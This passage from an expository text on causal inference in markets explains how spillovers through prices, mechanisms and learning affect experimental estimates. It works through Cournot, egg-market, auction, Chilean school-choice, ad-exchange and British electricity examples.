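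When the data do not determine a single answer, they may still limit it to a range. Lazzati derives such ranges from assumptions about behaviour and illustrates them with a restaurant chain. Suppose half of all neighbourhoods have a restaurant charging €20, where 60% of residents go, and the other half have one charging €30, where 40% go. We want to know what share would go if every restaurant charged €20. Each person's demand falls with the price and rises with everyone else's demand, because people like a popular restaurant. These two conditions imply that a neighbourhood's equilibrium demand falls with the price, at least if residents settle on its highest or lowest equilibrium. At €20, between 40% and 100% of residents in the expensive neighbourhoods would therefore go, so the overall share would be between 50% and 80%. If the chain also tends to charge more where demand is stronger,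 at least 60% of residents in the expensive neighbourhoods would go, and the overall share would be between 60% and 80%.

Lazzati applied this reasoning to police numbers and crime rates in New York State. The reasoning does not carry over directly to the Cournot market, because firms there cut output when their rivals raise theirs.

Everything so far depends on having the right mapping. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, distinguishes using a mapping to define the effect of interest from using it to claim that nothing else about the treatment assignment affects the outcome. In a study of whether a vaccine protects other members of the household, for example, researchers can define the household effect without claiming that infection never passes between households. Sävje defines the effect in such cases as the difference in expected outcomes between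 two exposures, averaged over all the assignments the experiment could have produced.

Suppose an analyst of the Cournot market records only whether a firm itself got the subsidy. With the same market and the same mapping, Sävje's definition gives an effect of 165 if the experimenter always subsidises two of the four firms, and 132 if a coin toss decides for each firm. An effect defined this way depends on the experiment's design as well as on the firms, so a government cannot use it as a forecast.

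Sävje proves that standard estimators still converge on the quantity defined this way if the errors caused by the wrong mapping are only weakly related across units. This is a much milder requirement than having no errors. But a single market with one price is an unfavourable case. If more firms than usual get the subsidy, the price falls and every firm earns less than the mapping predicts, so the errors all have the same sign.

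### When agents react to one another's outcomes

Menzel argues that in equilibrium models, the analyst's mapping from others' treatments to an agent's exposure is normally wrong. If your neighbours' vaccinations protect you directly, an analyst who knows who lives next to whom can measure your exposure by counting vaccinated neighbours. But if your behaviour and your neighbour's affect each other, the effect on you of treating her depends on how she reacts, and people's reactions differ in ways the analyst cannot observe.

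Suppose that one of the four firms in the Cournot market, Delta, can make at most 16 units. If Delta alone gets the subsidy, it cannot expand, so the price stays at 36 and its rivals still earn 256 each. If one of the other three gets it instead, that firm expands, the price falls to 35, and the firms without a subsidy earn 225 each. An unsubsidised firm with one subsidised rival can therefore earn either 256 or 225, depending on which rival it is. To write down the right mapping, the analyst would have to know which firms can expand when their costs fall, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to find out.

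Effects can also spread well beyond agents who are directly linked. Menzel gives the example of a rise in import competition, which affects a city's labour market directly and also reduces demand from other cities that buy its goods. Those cities have their own trading partners, so a shock in one city can reach others several links away, even if each city trades with only a few. A mapping that counts only direct partners would miss these effects.

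Menzel estimates a more modest quantity, the contingent average exposure effect. This is the average change in an agent's outcome when that agent's own exposure changes and everyone else keeps their assignment from the experiment. The simplest version is the direct effect given the assignment that occurred. In the original Cournot market, it is 138 if one firm has the subsidy, 132 if two do and 126 if three do. Each is a true causal effect, but which one the experiment estimates depends on the assignment drawn.

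Inverse-probability weighting estimates these effects from one large experiment without assuming that the exposure mapping is correct. It does require that the experiment's design meet certain conditions and that the average influence of one agent's treatment on others become small as the population grows. The second requirement excludes a market of four firms but allows a few very influential agents.

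The effect of treating one agent, given what others do, is useful for some decisions but not for others. Menzel contrasts a regulator deciding whether to approve a vaccine for individual patients with an institution deciding whether to require it of all its employees. The regulator may reasonably look at the benefit to one patient given what others do, but the institution also has to count the infections its employees would no longer pass on.

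For small policy changes, Menzel writes the total effect as the direct effect plus the effects of treating an agent's immediate neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Researchers can usually estimate the first few terms from an experiment, but in a connected network the distant terms increasingly depend on a single weighted total of everyone's treatment. That total is the same for every agent, so researchers cannot estimate its effect by comparing agents within one experiment.

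An extreme case is an epidemic that starts with one person. If the experiment gives that person an effective vaccine, nobody falls ill and the vaccine appears to do nothing for anyone else. Otherwise, the disease spreads and the vaccine protects many people. The researcher sees only one of these outcomes and cannot infer the other from it. Similarly, when a game has several equilibria, the estimates describe only responses near the one that occurred.

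Assuming more structure can close the gap. Suppose that each person has two neighbours, that treatment adds 3 to a person's outcome if the neighbours' outcomes stay the same, and that a change in one neighbour's outcome changes the person's own outcome by a fifth as much. If everyone is treated, each outcome rises by x, where x = 3 + 2 × 0.2 × x, so x = 5. Menzel shows that contingent effects are enough to estimate both the 3 and the 0.2 in a linear model like this one. For instance, the 0.2 is the effect of treating a person's neighbours on that person's outcome, divided by the effect on the neighbours' combined outcome.

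The calculation assumes that everyone reacts equally strongly. If reactions differ but never run in opposite directions, the same ratio estimates a weighted average of them, but the analyst does not know the weights and can no longer work out the total effect from it. Kline and Tamer (2017), in *Econometric Analysis of Models with Social Interactions*, describe a further obstacle, which Manski named the reflection problem in 1993. If other people's treatments also affect a person directly, and everyone in a group influences everyone else equally, researchers can measure only two effects from the data, that of one's own treatment and that of another person's. The model has three unknowns, so many combinations of them fit equally well. Researchers can learn more if groups differ in size, or if some people do not know all of their friends' friends.

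All firms in the Cournot market sell at the same price. In the half-subsidised test that price is 34, so comparing the four firms with each other cannot show what they would earn at 32. Munro, Wager and Xu solve this problem by adding small random changes to the prices that individual participants face, but their method works only in markets where no participant is large enough to move the price.

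## Effects that travel through market prices

In the Cournot market, a subsidy for some firms hurts the others only because it lowers the price they all get. When interference works this way, the analyst can replace the full list of who is treated with one number, the price. She needs to know how people act at a given price with and without the treatment, and how far the price moves when everyone is treated.

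### A tuition subsidy

Economists often estimate how tuition fees affect college attendance by comparing young people in places with different fees. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, asked whether such estimates can predict the effect of a national subsidy. A national subsidy produces many more graduates, which lowers their wages relative to those of other workers and makes college less attractive. The local comparisons don't capture this effect of wages on attendance.

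They answered the question with a simulated economy in which people of different ages work side by side. Young people differ in how easily they learn and in the skills they start with, and they choose between college and work. Everyone keeps learning after school, and their savings supply the economy's capital. Employers combine capital with the skills of college and high-school graduates, and the wage for each kind of skill depends on how much of it is available. The model reproduces enrolment, wage growth and the capital stock in the United States in the mid-1980s.

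Heckman and his co-authors then raised the tuition subsidy by $500 and paid for it with a proportional tax. If wages stay at their old levels, college attendance rises by 5.3%, from 44.7% of people to about 47.1%. If wages adjust, it rises by 0.46%, to about 44.9%.

The small response depends on young people foreseeing that graduates' wages will fall. When the simulated students foresee this, the short-run effect is also very small, but when they assume that current wages will last, it is much closer to the fixed-wage estimate.

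Heckman and colleagues also simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000 to show who gains and who loses. The table gives the change in after-tax lifetime earnings, in 1995 dollars.

| Choice without and with the subsidy | Share of people | At the old tax rate | At the new tax rate | Including tuition savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school, high school | 52.8% | +9,512 | −24 | −24 |
| High school, college | 2.5% | −4,231 | −13,446 | +1,529 |
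| College, high school | 0.3% | −46,711 | −57,139 | −53,019 |
| College, college | 44.4% | −7,654 | −18,204 | +420 |

About 97% of people make the same college choice with or without the subsidy, but it still changes their earnings. People who never go to college earn more because their skills become scarcer, but the higher tax takes the gain away. An analyst therefore can't use either those who always go or those who never go as an unaffected comparison group. A few people even leave college because of the subsidy.

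All these figures come from a simulation, not an observed reform. The gap between 5.3% and 0.46% depends on how much wages fall as graduates become more common. The general pattern held when the economists changed the tax schedule and when they let tuition costs rise with enrolment.

### Direct and indirect effects

Modeling a whole economy requires many assumptions. Munro and colleagues showed that an experiment within one large market can replace most of them if the goal is to estimate the effect of expanding the treatment slightly.

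Suppose each of a village's many households buys 14 − p eggs a week, where p is the price in pesos. A cash transfer would lead a household to buy three more eggs at any price. Farmers supply 2 + p/2 eggs per household. Without the transfer, the price is 8 pesos and each household buys 6 eggs. If every household gets the transfer, the price is 10 pesos and each buys 7, so the global effect is one egg a week per household.

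If a random half of the households get the transfer, the price rises to 9. Households with the transfer eat 8 eggs and the others eat 5, a difference of three. Both groups pay the higher price, so this difference does not include the effect of the price increase.

Munro and his co-authors split the effect of treating one more participant into two parts. The direct effect is the change in that participant's own outcome, which is +3 eggs in the village. The average indirect effect is the total change in everyone else's outcomes.

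One household's transfer hardly changes the price, but that small change affects every household, so the total effect does not shrink to zero as the village grows. The sum of the two effects is the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment.

In a large market, the indirect effect is the product of three terms:

1. **The effect of the treatment on net demand.** Net demand is what participants want to buy minus what they want to sell at the current price. The transfer raises it by 3 eggs per household.
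2. **The price rise needed to absorb one more egg of net demand.** When the price rises by one peso, households buy one egg less and farmers supply half an egg more, so net demand falls by 1.5. The price must therefore rise by 1/1.5, or about 0.67 pesos, per egg.
3. **The effect of the price on the outcome.** Each extra peso means that a household eats one egg less.

The product is 3 × 0.67 × (−1) = −2. Adding the direct effect gives 3 − 2 = 1 egg, which equals the global effect. The match is exact because supply and demand are straight lines here. If they were curved, the sum would give only the effect of a small expansion of the transfer.

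A standard randomised trial gives the direct effect. If the experimenter also records purchases and sales, the trial gives the effect on net demand. It cannot show how people respond to the price, because everyone in the trial faces the same price.

### Small random price changes

The experimenter can estimate the missing terms by randomly giving each participant a small discount or surcharge, independently of the treatment. In the half-treated village, a coin toss could decide whether a household pays 8.90 or 9.10 pesos. Households that pay 9.10 would buy 0.2 fewer eggs than those that pay 8.90, or one fewer egg per peso. Small random bonuses and fees for farmers would likewise show that supply rises by half an egg per peso. The discounts and surcharges balance out, so the market price stays close to 9 pesos.

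Munro and colleagues suggest changing prices enough for participants to notice, but by no more than 1% or 2%. Larger changes would give more precise estimates but would disturb the market.

The method was tested on a simulated village, using a model of egg prices and child growth fitted to data from a cash-transfer experiment in the Philippines that randomised whole villages. In the villages that got the transfer, eggs cost more and children in ineligible families did worse.

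The outcome is a child's height for its age, in standard deviations. Over 1,000 simulated trials with 2,000 households each, the estimated direct effect averaged 0.317 and the indirect effect −0.132, for a total of 0.185. A plain trial would overstate the benefit of expanding the programme by about 70%. The estimates were right on average, but the estimated indirect effect varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.082, so most single trials of this size could not distinguish it from zero.

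Data from a plain trial are enough to choose who should get the transfer without changing the price. The best rule gives it to households whose children gain a lot relative to the extra eggs the household buys. Park (2026), in *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium*, also lets the price adjust and finds conditions under which subsidising one household becomes more valuable as more others get the subsidy. Under these conditions, a computer can find the exact best allocation in a reasonable time.

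The price-perturbation method rests on several assumptions:

- Participants affect each other only through the observed prices of a limited number of goods. If neighbours also share food or advice, the analyst must add another term. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) splits the total into a direct effect, an indirect effect through local contacts and an indirect effect through the price.
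- The market is large, and each participant takes the price as given, which rules out the four Cournot firms.
- Only one price clears the market, and average behaviour changes smoothly as the price changes.
- The experimenter can charge different people different prices. Ride-hailing companies already offer random discounts, but law or reputation may prevent this elsewhere.

Small price changes also show only how people behave near the current price, not what they would do if a large programme raised it by half.

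### Re-running an auction or a school assignment

In an auction, the rules specify how bids determine the price, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate this. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2026) uses such knowledge to estimate the global effect from a single market without a price experiment. The method covers cutoff mechanisms, in which a few numbers determine who gets what.

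A uniform-price auction, for example, sells many identical units to the highest bidders at one price, which is the cutoff. Deferred acceptance, which many cities use to assign school places, also produces cutoffs. Each student applies to her favourite school, which provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and the process repeats until no one is rejected. Each full school's cutoff is the lowest priority score it admitted, and each student goes to the school she ranks highest among those whose cutoffs she meets.

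Suppose a uniform-price auction has enough units for half of its many bidders, whose valuations are uniformly distributed between €0 and €100. Everyone bids her valuation. A product demonstration would add €10 to a bidder's valuation. The outcome is the bidder's gain, which is her valuation minus the price if she wins and zero otherwise.

| Who sees the demonstration | Price | Average gain with it | Average gain without it |
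|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €50 | | €12.50 |
| A random half | €55 | €15.13 | €10.13 |
| Everyone | €60 | €12.50 | |

The test on half the bidders shows a gain of €5, but the global effect is zero because the price rises by as much as the valuations. The analyst can find this from the test alone. She counts each bid from those who saw the demonstration twice, so that they stand for all bidders, and reruns the auction with the original number of units. This gives a price of €60 and an average gain of €12.50. Doing the same with the other half gives a price of €50 and the same average gain.

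Without randomised treatment, the analyst weights each report by the inverse of its estimated probability of treatment, given the person's characteristics. Munro's estimator also corrects for errors in these weights. It uses the weights to find a provisional cutoff, predicts from people's characteristics who would win at that cutoff and how much they would gain, and runs the mechanism again with slightly adjusted capacities.

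Munro compared this estimator with a structural one, which assumes a particular shape for the distribution of bids. In simulated auctions with 10,000 bidders, the structural estimator did slightly better when the assumed shape was correct, with a typical error of 0.005 against 0.007. When the assumed shape was wrong, the structural estimator's typical error was 0.050 against 0.009.

### Information about schools in Chile

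Chile assigns school places by a version of deferred acceptance. Munro studied 114,749 applicants to ninth grade in 2020 and asked whether information about school quality helps low-income families get into schools in the top half by test scores. The treatment was whether a parent said in a survey that they knew the official performance category of their child's school, and about 53% said they did.

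Among low-income families without this information, 38% put a top-half school first on their list. The information raised that share by an estimated 2.6 percentage points. Fewer of these families got into such schools, because places are limited.

Munro estimated that the information raises low-income families' chance of a place in a top-half school by 1.52 points (standard error 0.39) if this competition is ignored. Re-running the mechanism with everyone informed and with no one informed gave 0.70 points (standard error 0.36). The first estimate is higher because, in the actual market, informed families face less competition for good schools than they would if every family were informed, and uninformed families face more than they would if none were.

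The global estimate is just under two standard errors from zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The treatment was not random, so parents who know about school quality may differ from others in ways the data don't record. The analysis also counts the 24% who didn't answer the question as uninformed. However, Munro reports that Allende, Gallego and Neilson, who ran a randomised information experiment in Chile and used a model of school choice, also concluded that competition for places greatly reduces the effect.

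### Reports that do not depend on the treatment rule

Re-running the mechanism gives the right answer only if people's reports depend on their own treatment and not on how many others are treated. Munro applies the stable unit treatment value assumption to reports while dropping it for outcomes. A bidder who has seen the demonstration may win less often when everyone has seen it, but the assumption requires her bid to stay the same. Data from a single market can't show whether bids meet this requirement.

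If the mechanism is strategy-proof, strategic behaviour cannot violate the condition, because reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Strategy-proof mechanisms include second-price auctions, uniform-price auctions in which each bidder wants one unit and winners pay the highest losing bid, and deferred acceptance when families can list as many schools as they like, as in Chile. The condition can also hold without strategy-proofness, as long as people misreport in the same way under every treatment rule.

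The condition fails in first-price auctions. Suppose Anna and Ben's valuations of a painting are each equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100, and learning its history doubles a bidder's valuation. In the test, each of them gets this information with probability one half, and neither knows whether the other has it. In equilibrium, each bids the other's average valuation, given that it is lower than their own. Bidding half one's valuation is a special case.

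Suppose Anna has the information and values the painting at €200. Ben's valuation averages €75 in the test, so she bids €75. If both always had the information, his valuation would average €100 and she would bid €100. An analyst who re-ran the auction on the informed bids from the test would forecast an average revenue of about €55 when both are informed, but the true average is €66.67. Under second-price rules, Anna would bid €200 in both cases, and the forecast would be correct.

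The condition also fails under immediate acceptance, another way to assign school places. Each school first admits students who listed it first, and these places are final. A family that lists a popular school first and misses out may find that its second choice is already full. If an information campaign makes good schools more popular, some families will stop listing them first, even though their own information has not changed.

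People's reports can also depend on others' treatment for non-strategic reasons. For example, informed parents in Chile may talk to their neighbours. Munro assumes that these conversations do not affect the neighbours' lists. When this is doubtful, the analyst can assume a limit on how much reports respond, such as a 50-cent change in the bid for every euro change in the price. The analyst can then calculate the range of global effects that are consistent with the data if the limit holds.

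### Who loses the place

Re-running a mechanism shows which students would get each school place, but not what those students would earn ten years later. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) shows how to include such later outcomes when evaluating small reforms.

Suppose a university has a fixed number of places and admits applicants above a cutoff score. In a trial, free tutoring raises applicants' later earnings by an average of €500 a year and their chance of getting a place by 10 percentage points. When the university tutors slightly more people, the cutoff rises a little, and for each place a tutored applicant gains, an applicant who was just above the old cutoff loses one. If a place is worth €3,000 a year to these displaced applicants, they lose 0.10 × €3,000 = €300 a year for each additional person tutored. The net benefit is €200 a year,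 less than half of what the trial found.

Researchers can estimate the €3,000 with regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. They don't need to know how many applicants are near the cutoff, because two effects cancel out. When more applicants are near it, a given small rise in the cutoff displaces more people, but a smaller rise is enough to free one place.

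The calculation does not extend to a large tutoring programme, which would raise the cutoff much further and exclude people who are well above it today. All of those people now get places, so there are no data on what they would earn without one. A lottery avoids this problem because some applicants of every kind win and others lose, and comparing their outcomes shows what a place is worth to each kind. For other mechanisms, Arkhangelsky and Rutgers argue that any forecast of a large reform must extrapolate from what happens at the cutoff.

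They also assume that reports do not depend on who else gets the treatment, and they discuss what to do when this fails. In a first-price auction, economic theory can often recover each bidder's valuation from the bids, and the same calculation then works with valuations in place of bids. In school assignment, many different preferences may be consistent with the same list, so the data often do not determine students' preferences.

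### Changing the rules themselves

These methods can estimate market-wide effects from one market with many participants, whereas Aronow and Samii's weighting method would need many markets. They work because the treatment changes what people want or know, while the rules that turn their actions into prices and places stay the same.

A change of mechanism alters those rules, but a few cases still fit. If a mechanism is strategy-proof before and after the change, and the same people take part, the analyst can apply the new rules to the old reports. Anna bids €80 in a second-price auction with or without a €50 reserve price, so bids recorded without a reserve are enough to calculate how adding one would change revenue. A city that uses deferred acceptance could likewise re-run it on last year's lists with more places or different priorities.

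Most changes of mechanism do not meet this condition. When an auction house switches from first-price to second-price rules, bidders stop bidding half their valuations, and their old bids don't directly show how they would bid under the new rules. Small random price changes would not help, because they reveal only how bidders respond to a slightly different price under the old rules. The house would first have to work out valuations from the old bids, which requires a theory of how bidders chose those bids.

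## Short-run and long-run effects

The auction house could run the new format and record what it earns instead of working out valuations. The result would depend on when it measured, because a test measures the long-run effect only if behaviour during the test lasts. After real changes of payment rules, prices have taken from about five weeks to three and a half years to settle.

### Bidders who learn to bid less

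Suppose the house instead switches from second-price to first-price rules. Let 1 stand for €100, so Anna's and Ben's valuations lie between 0 and 1. As before, the seller earns 1/3 per painting on average under either format once bidders are in equilibrium.

But on the first evening under first-price rules, Anna and Ben still bid their valuations out of habit. The seller now collects the higher valuation, which averages 2/3, so average revenue doubles. The winner gains nothing, so both bidders have a reason to bid below their valuations, a practice the advertising industry calls bid shading. Once both bid half their valuations, average revenue is back at 1/3. The switch therefore raises average revenue by 1/3 per painting in the short run and has no effect on it in the long run.

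Suppose that in each round both bidders close a fraction λ of the gap between their current bid and half their valuation. After t rounds, (1 − λ)ᵗ of the original gap remains, so they bid 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − λ)ᵗ of their valuations. Multiplying this by 2/3 gives the seller's average revenue, and subtracting the old revenue of 1/3 gives the effect of the switch at round t:

(1/3)(1 − λ)ᵗ

The table shows the path for λ = 0.2.

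| Round | Bid on a painting worth 0.80 to the bidder | Average revenue | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.443 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.369 | 0.036 |

Randomisation does not make a short test measure the long-run effect. Suppose there are thousands of pairs like Anna and Ben, with the two bidders in each pair bidding only against each other, and a coin toss decides which pairs get the new rules. If the test runs for rounds 0 to 9, the average difference in revenue is 0.149, a gain of 45% over the old format. With so many pairs the margin of error is tiny, and the true long-run effect of zero lies far outside it. Adding more pairs would narrow the margin but would not bring the estimate closer to zero. A switchback test, which moves a whole market back and forth between the two formats, has the same problem if each spell ends before bidders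 have adapted.

### The switch to first-price advertising auctions

Bidders for online advertising had to make this adjustment around 2019, when many of the exchanges that auction space on web pages moved from second-price to first-price rules. Demand-side platforms bid in these auctions on behalf of advertisers, and publishers, who own the web pages, are the sellers.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studied an exchange where publishers changed auction format at different times, so those that had not yet changed could serve as a comparison group. The average price of an ad jumped as soon as a publisher changed format, by 35% to 75% in the January 2022 version of the paper.

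The July 2026 version covers four waves of switches. It uses difference-in-differences and synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices moved in parallel with the switchers'. Some of the results depend on the specification. The price increase faded within 30 to 60 days after the later waves, but not after the first. A designer who saw only the first wave might have concluded that first-price rules raise revenue permanently.

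Goke and colleagues interpret the pattern as learning, in which bidders shaded too little at first and then corrected themselves. They had daily average prices for each publisher and bidder, so they could not check this against individual bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) were able to do so in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, which studies another platform that switched in early 2019. They compared a large American website with the same publisher's sites in countries where the switch came later. Revenue and prices rose and then returned to the expected level after about five weeks, much as Goke and colleagues had found.

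They then looked at 19 million bids that four demand-side platforms made for 11 long-running ads, from one month before the switch to three months after it. For each ad, they could compare bids by the same bidder for the same position on the same website. Bids fell by only about 5% on average, and the price these bidders paid per ad shown rose by about 35%.

To judge whether the bids were too high, Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated how much a bidder would have to value an ad slot for its bid to make sense. Suppose a bid of 50 cents wins 10% of the time and a bid of 40 cents would win 8% of the time. A bidder who values the slot at x cents gains 0.10 × (x − 50) on average from bidding 50 and 0.08 × (x − 40) from bidding 40, so the higher bid is better only if x is more than 90. Under the old second-price rules, the bidder's best bid was its valuation. If it used to bid 60 cents and its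 valuation hasn't changed, it would gain 1 cent on average from bidding 50 and 1.6 cents from bidding 40. By bidding 50, it is acting as though the slot had become at least 50% more valuable.

On average, the valuations needed to justify the new bids were at least 30% higher than the old ones, and this gap did not shrink over the three months. At the end, bidders were still shading their bids too little on about three quarters of the ads.

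Higher bids could also reflect a real increase in the value of the slots, but bids did not climb steadily after the switch, as they would have if advertisers' demand had been rising with the season. As a stricter check, Alcobendas and Zeithammer treated each ad's highest weekly average bid before the switch as its true valuation. Bids for five of the 11 ads exceeded that valuation by at least 10% throughout the period after the switch, and bids for two more did so in over half of the weeks.

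The 11 ads are not typical, since most ads run for much less time, and their bidders may have paid little attention to old campaigns. Still, the price increase on the website disappeared in five weeks while these bidders hardly adapted. Other changes must have lowered prices, such as heavier shading on new ads or by other bidders, or advertisers moving money to other websites. So a designer can't infer from stable revenue that all bidders have finished adapting, and revenue could change again if the slow ones corrected their bids later.

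Bidders can't easily learn the right bid from their own records. They bid low when a slot looks unattractive, and their rivals tend to bid low for the same slots, so low bids win more often than the same bids would for attractive slots. To find out what a lower bid would achieve, a bidder has to deliberately vary its bids for similar slots.

### Three and a half years in an electricity market

Britain's electricity grid has to run at close to 50 cycles per second. The frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, so National Grid, which ran the network, paid some generators to stand ready to adjust their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, generators had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt hour. From then on, each generating unit submitted a monthly bid, and National Grid paid the units it used whatever they had bid.

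Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed this market for six years and divided its history into three phases.

| Phase | Average price (£ per megawatt hour) | Units changing their bid each month | Usual size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from 3.1 to 7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to 4.8 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
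| June 2009 to October 2011 | Stayed between 4.3 and 5.1 | 3 in 10 | About £0.50 |

Before the middle of 2009, demand for the service, the firms in the market and their costs changed little, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the early movements to learning. None of the firms knew how its rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would react to prices. Some kept the same bid for months and others followed a rival. Some submitted different bids for identical generators, apparently to see what would happen. A manager at Drax, the firm with the largest sales, later said that "to some extent it was guess work".

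Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006 and more than tripled its revenue from it within a year. Its steep bid increases in late 2006 and early 2007 drove the price to its peak. Then two other power stations, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax, which lowered its own bids in response. At the end of 2007, Drax raised its bid for two months, saw that nobody else did the same, and lowered it again.

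A regulator who judged the reform after sixteen months would have seen the price rise by about £5.50. Once the market had settled, the increase was only about £3. Both figures come from comparing the market before and after the reform, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that little else changed.

The firms had little to gain from adapting faster. Doraszelski and colleagues found that most of the large firms' bids were about 15% to 20% away from the bids that would have been best in hindsight. But Pakes (2018), in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, reports that the firms lost only 3.5% of their potential profit on average.

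In the auction example, suppose Anna values a painting at 0.80 and Ben bids half his valuation. Her best bid is 0.40, which earns her 0.32 on average. A bid of 0.48 is 20% too high but still earns her 0.307, only 4% less. If she and Ben both bid 20% too much, however, the seller's revenue is 20% above its equilibrium level. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed in 1985 that, more generally, a mistake can cost each agent very little and still change the market outcome a lot. The market may therefore take a long time to settle.

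### Forecasting with learning or with equilibrium

Economists usually predict the result of a reform by computing the new equilibrium. Doraszelski and colleagues tested this approach against models in which firms learn. In one of the best of these models, each firm expects its rivals to repeat last month's bids (a simple case of fictitious play), estimates from past data how strongly National Grid reacts to prices, and chooses the bid that seems most profitable. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual price, in pounds per megawatt hour.

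| Forecast | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Learning, one month ahead | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Learning, many months ahead | 0.31 | 0.27 |

For forecasts many months ahead, the economists fed the learning model its own earlier predictions instead of the real bids. Even so, its error in the middle phase was little more than half that of the equilibrium forecast. The equilibrium price depends only on demand and costs, which barely changed. The equilibrium forecast was therefore near the final price from the start, while real bids took two years to get there. In the last phase, the equilibrium forecast did about as well as the one-month learning forecast and better than the longer-range one.

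The table somewhat overstates how well the learning approach performs, because the economists tried fifteen versions of it and this is one of the best. Versions in which firms also had to learn about monthly shifts in demand did worse than the equilibrium forecast. The equilibrium forecast, in turn, fits the last phase well partly because Doraszelski and colleagues assumed that firms made no systematic mistakes in that phase when they estimated the firms' costs.

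A more serious limitation is that the learning forecasts start in March 2007. Pakes explains that the team left out the first phase because they knew of no usable model of firms that experiment while competing with each other. A regulator deciding on the reform in 2005 would have needed a forecast for those first sixteen months.

### Choosing the horizon

The time T at which the analyst measures the long-run effect CE(T) can determine whether a reform looks worthwhile. Suppose first-price auctions cost Anna and Ben's auction house an extra 0.05 per painting for new software, and the house sells one painting per round. With λ = 0.2, the house gains from the switch in rounds 0 to 8 and loses in every later round.

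Over all rounds, the extra revenue from bidders who have not yet adapted adds up to (1/3)/0.2, or about 1.67, which covers the cost of the software for 33 rounds. The house should therefore switch if it expects to keep the new rules for 20 rounds, but not if it expects to keep them for 100. It needs the effect in every round, including the transition, to see this, because the long-run effect alone, a loss of 0.05 per painting, would lead it to reject the switch in both cases.

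An analyst can test whether a market has settled by checking whether agents are still making avoidable mistakes. Doraszelski and colleagues measured a generating unit's error each month by estimating how much its profit would have changed if it had bid slightly more. They then tested whether this error predicted the next month's error among units that had changed their bids in between. In the first phase, each extra £1 of error predicted an extra £0.39 the next month. This fell to £0.13 in the second phase and £0.03 in the third, when firms that revised their bids no longer repeated old mistakes. The test requires estimates of demand and costs, but it can reveal continuing adaptation that a stable average price would hide.

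Technology companies have often compared short and long tests, and *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by 2.5% in the long run.

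This evidence is reassuring about short tests of changes to a product whose users do not compete with one another, but less so for tests of an auction or a market, where each agent's best action shifts as the others adapt. Two months would have been long enough to see the price increase fade on the advertising platforms, but not to learn much about the electricity market. *Evaluating for the long term* also lists cases where the sign of the effect tends to reverse. For example, charging players more in a game raises revenue until enough of them leave.

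If an experimenter can't wait, she can extrapolate. Google found that the effects of showing users more or fewer ads follow a simple exponential curve that changes quickly at first and then levels off. The effect in the auction example has the same shape. For any such curve, three measurements at equal intervals, e₀, e₁ and e₂, are enough to calculate the level at which it will settle:

(e₀ × e₂ − e₁²) / (e₀ + e₂ − 2e₁)

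The formula gives zero, the true long-run effect, from the effects at rounds 0, 5 and 10. But it works only if agents keep closing the same fraction of the gap. A smooth curve fitted to the first sixteen months of the electricity market could not have predicted that the price would stop rising and fall by a third.

### Markets that never settle

A long-run effect exists only if behaviour settles, which may not happen. Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors, and each always chooses the move that would have beaten the other's last one. If Anna starts with rock and Ben with scissors, they repeat a six-round cycle in which Anna wins the odd rounds and Ben wins the even ones, so the winner keeps alternating however long they play. The average does settle, since each wins half of the rounds, so an analyst could define the long-run effect as a difference between averages over a long period.

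Players who remember more than the last move can also cycle forever. Doraszelski and colleagues cite a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley in which players respond to all of each other's past moves and still never learn to predict them. They therefore treat it as a finding, rather than an assumption, that the electricity firms ended up close to an equilibrium.

Market conditions may also change before agents have finished adapting. In the British market, fuel prices rose and more power stations became active towards the end of the period. In July 2010, National Grid nearly doubled the amount of frequency response it bought through separate long-term contracts. By then the firms knew their market and adjusted quickly. If the same changes had come in 2006, researchers could not have separated their effects from those of learning.

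### When the short run matters

Some decisions depend on the short-run effect rather than the long-run one. A government that sells a set of radio licences only once collects revenue from the bids in that sale, so it doesn't need to know what firms would have bid after ten such sales. A platform that expects to change its rules again next year also has little use for an estimate of an effect that takes three years to appear.

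Someone bears the cost of the transition even when a reform is permanent. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that supplying frequency response cost the generators £1.318 per megawatt hour, compared with £1.313 in equilibrium, so slow learning wasted almost no resources. But at the peak, National Grid paid about £2.50 per megawatt hour more than it would after bids settled, and it passed its costs on to generators, distributors and ultimately the households and firms that used electricity.

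## Randomising whole markets or whole periods

Two markets with no participants in common can serve as each other's comparison group, unlike competitors within one market. Experimenters therefore often keep the potential-outcomes model but randomise larger units. They assign rules to a whole town, or to a whole market for a few hours or weeks, so the result includes the effects that agents have on one another under those rules. However, randomising towns gives far fewer units than randomising people, and a few hours may not give agents time to adapt.

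### One toss for each market

In cluster randomisation, the experimenter groups agents who affect one another and gives everyone in a group the same treatment. If the treatment of one group does not change outcomes in another, the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated groups estimates the global effect.

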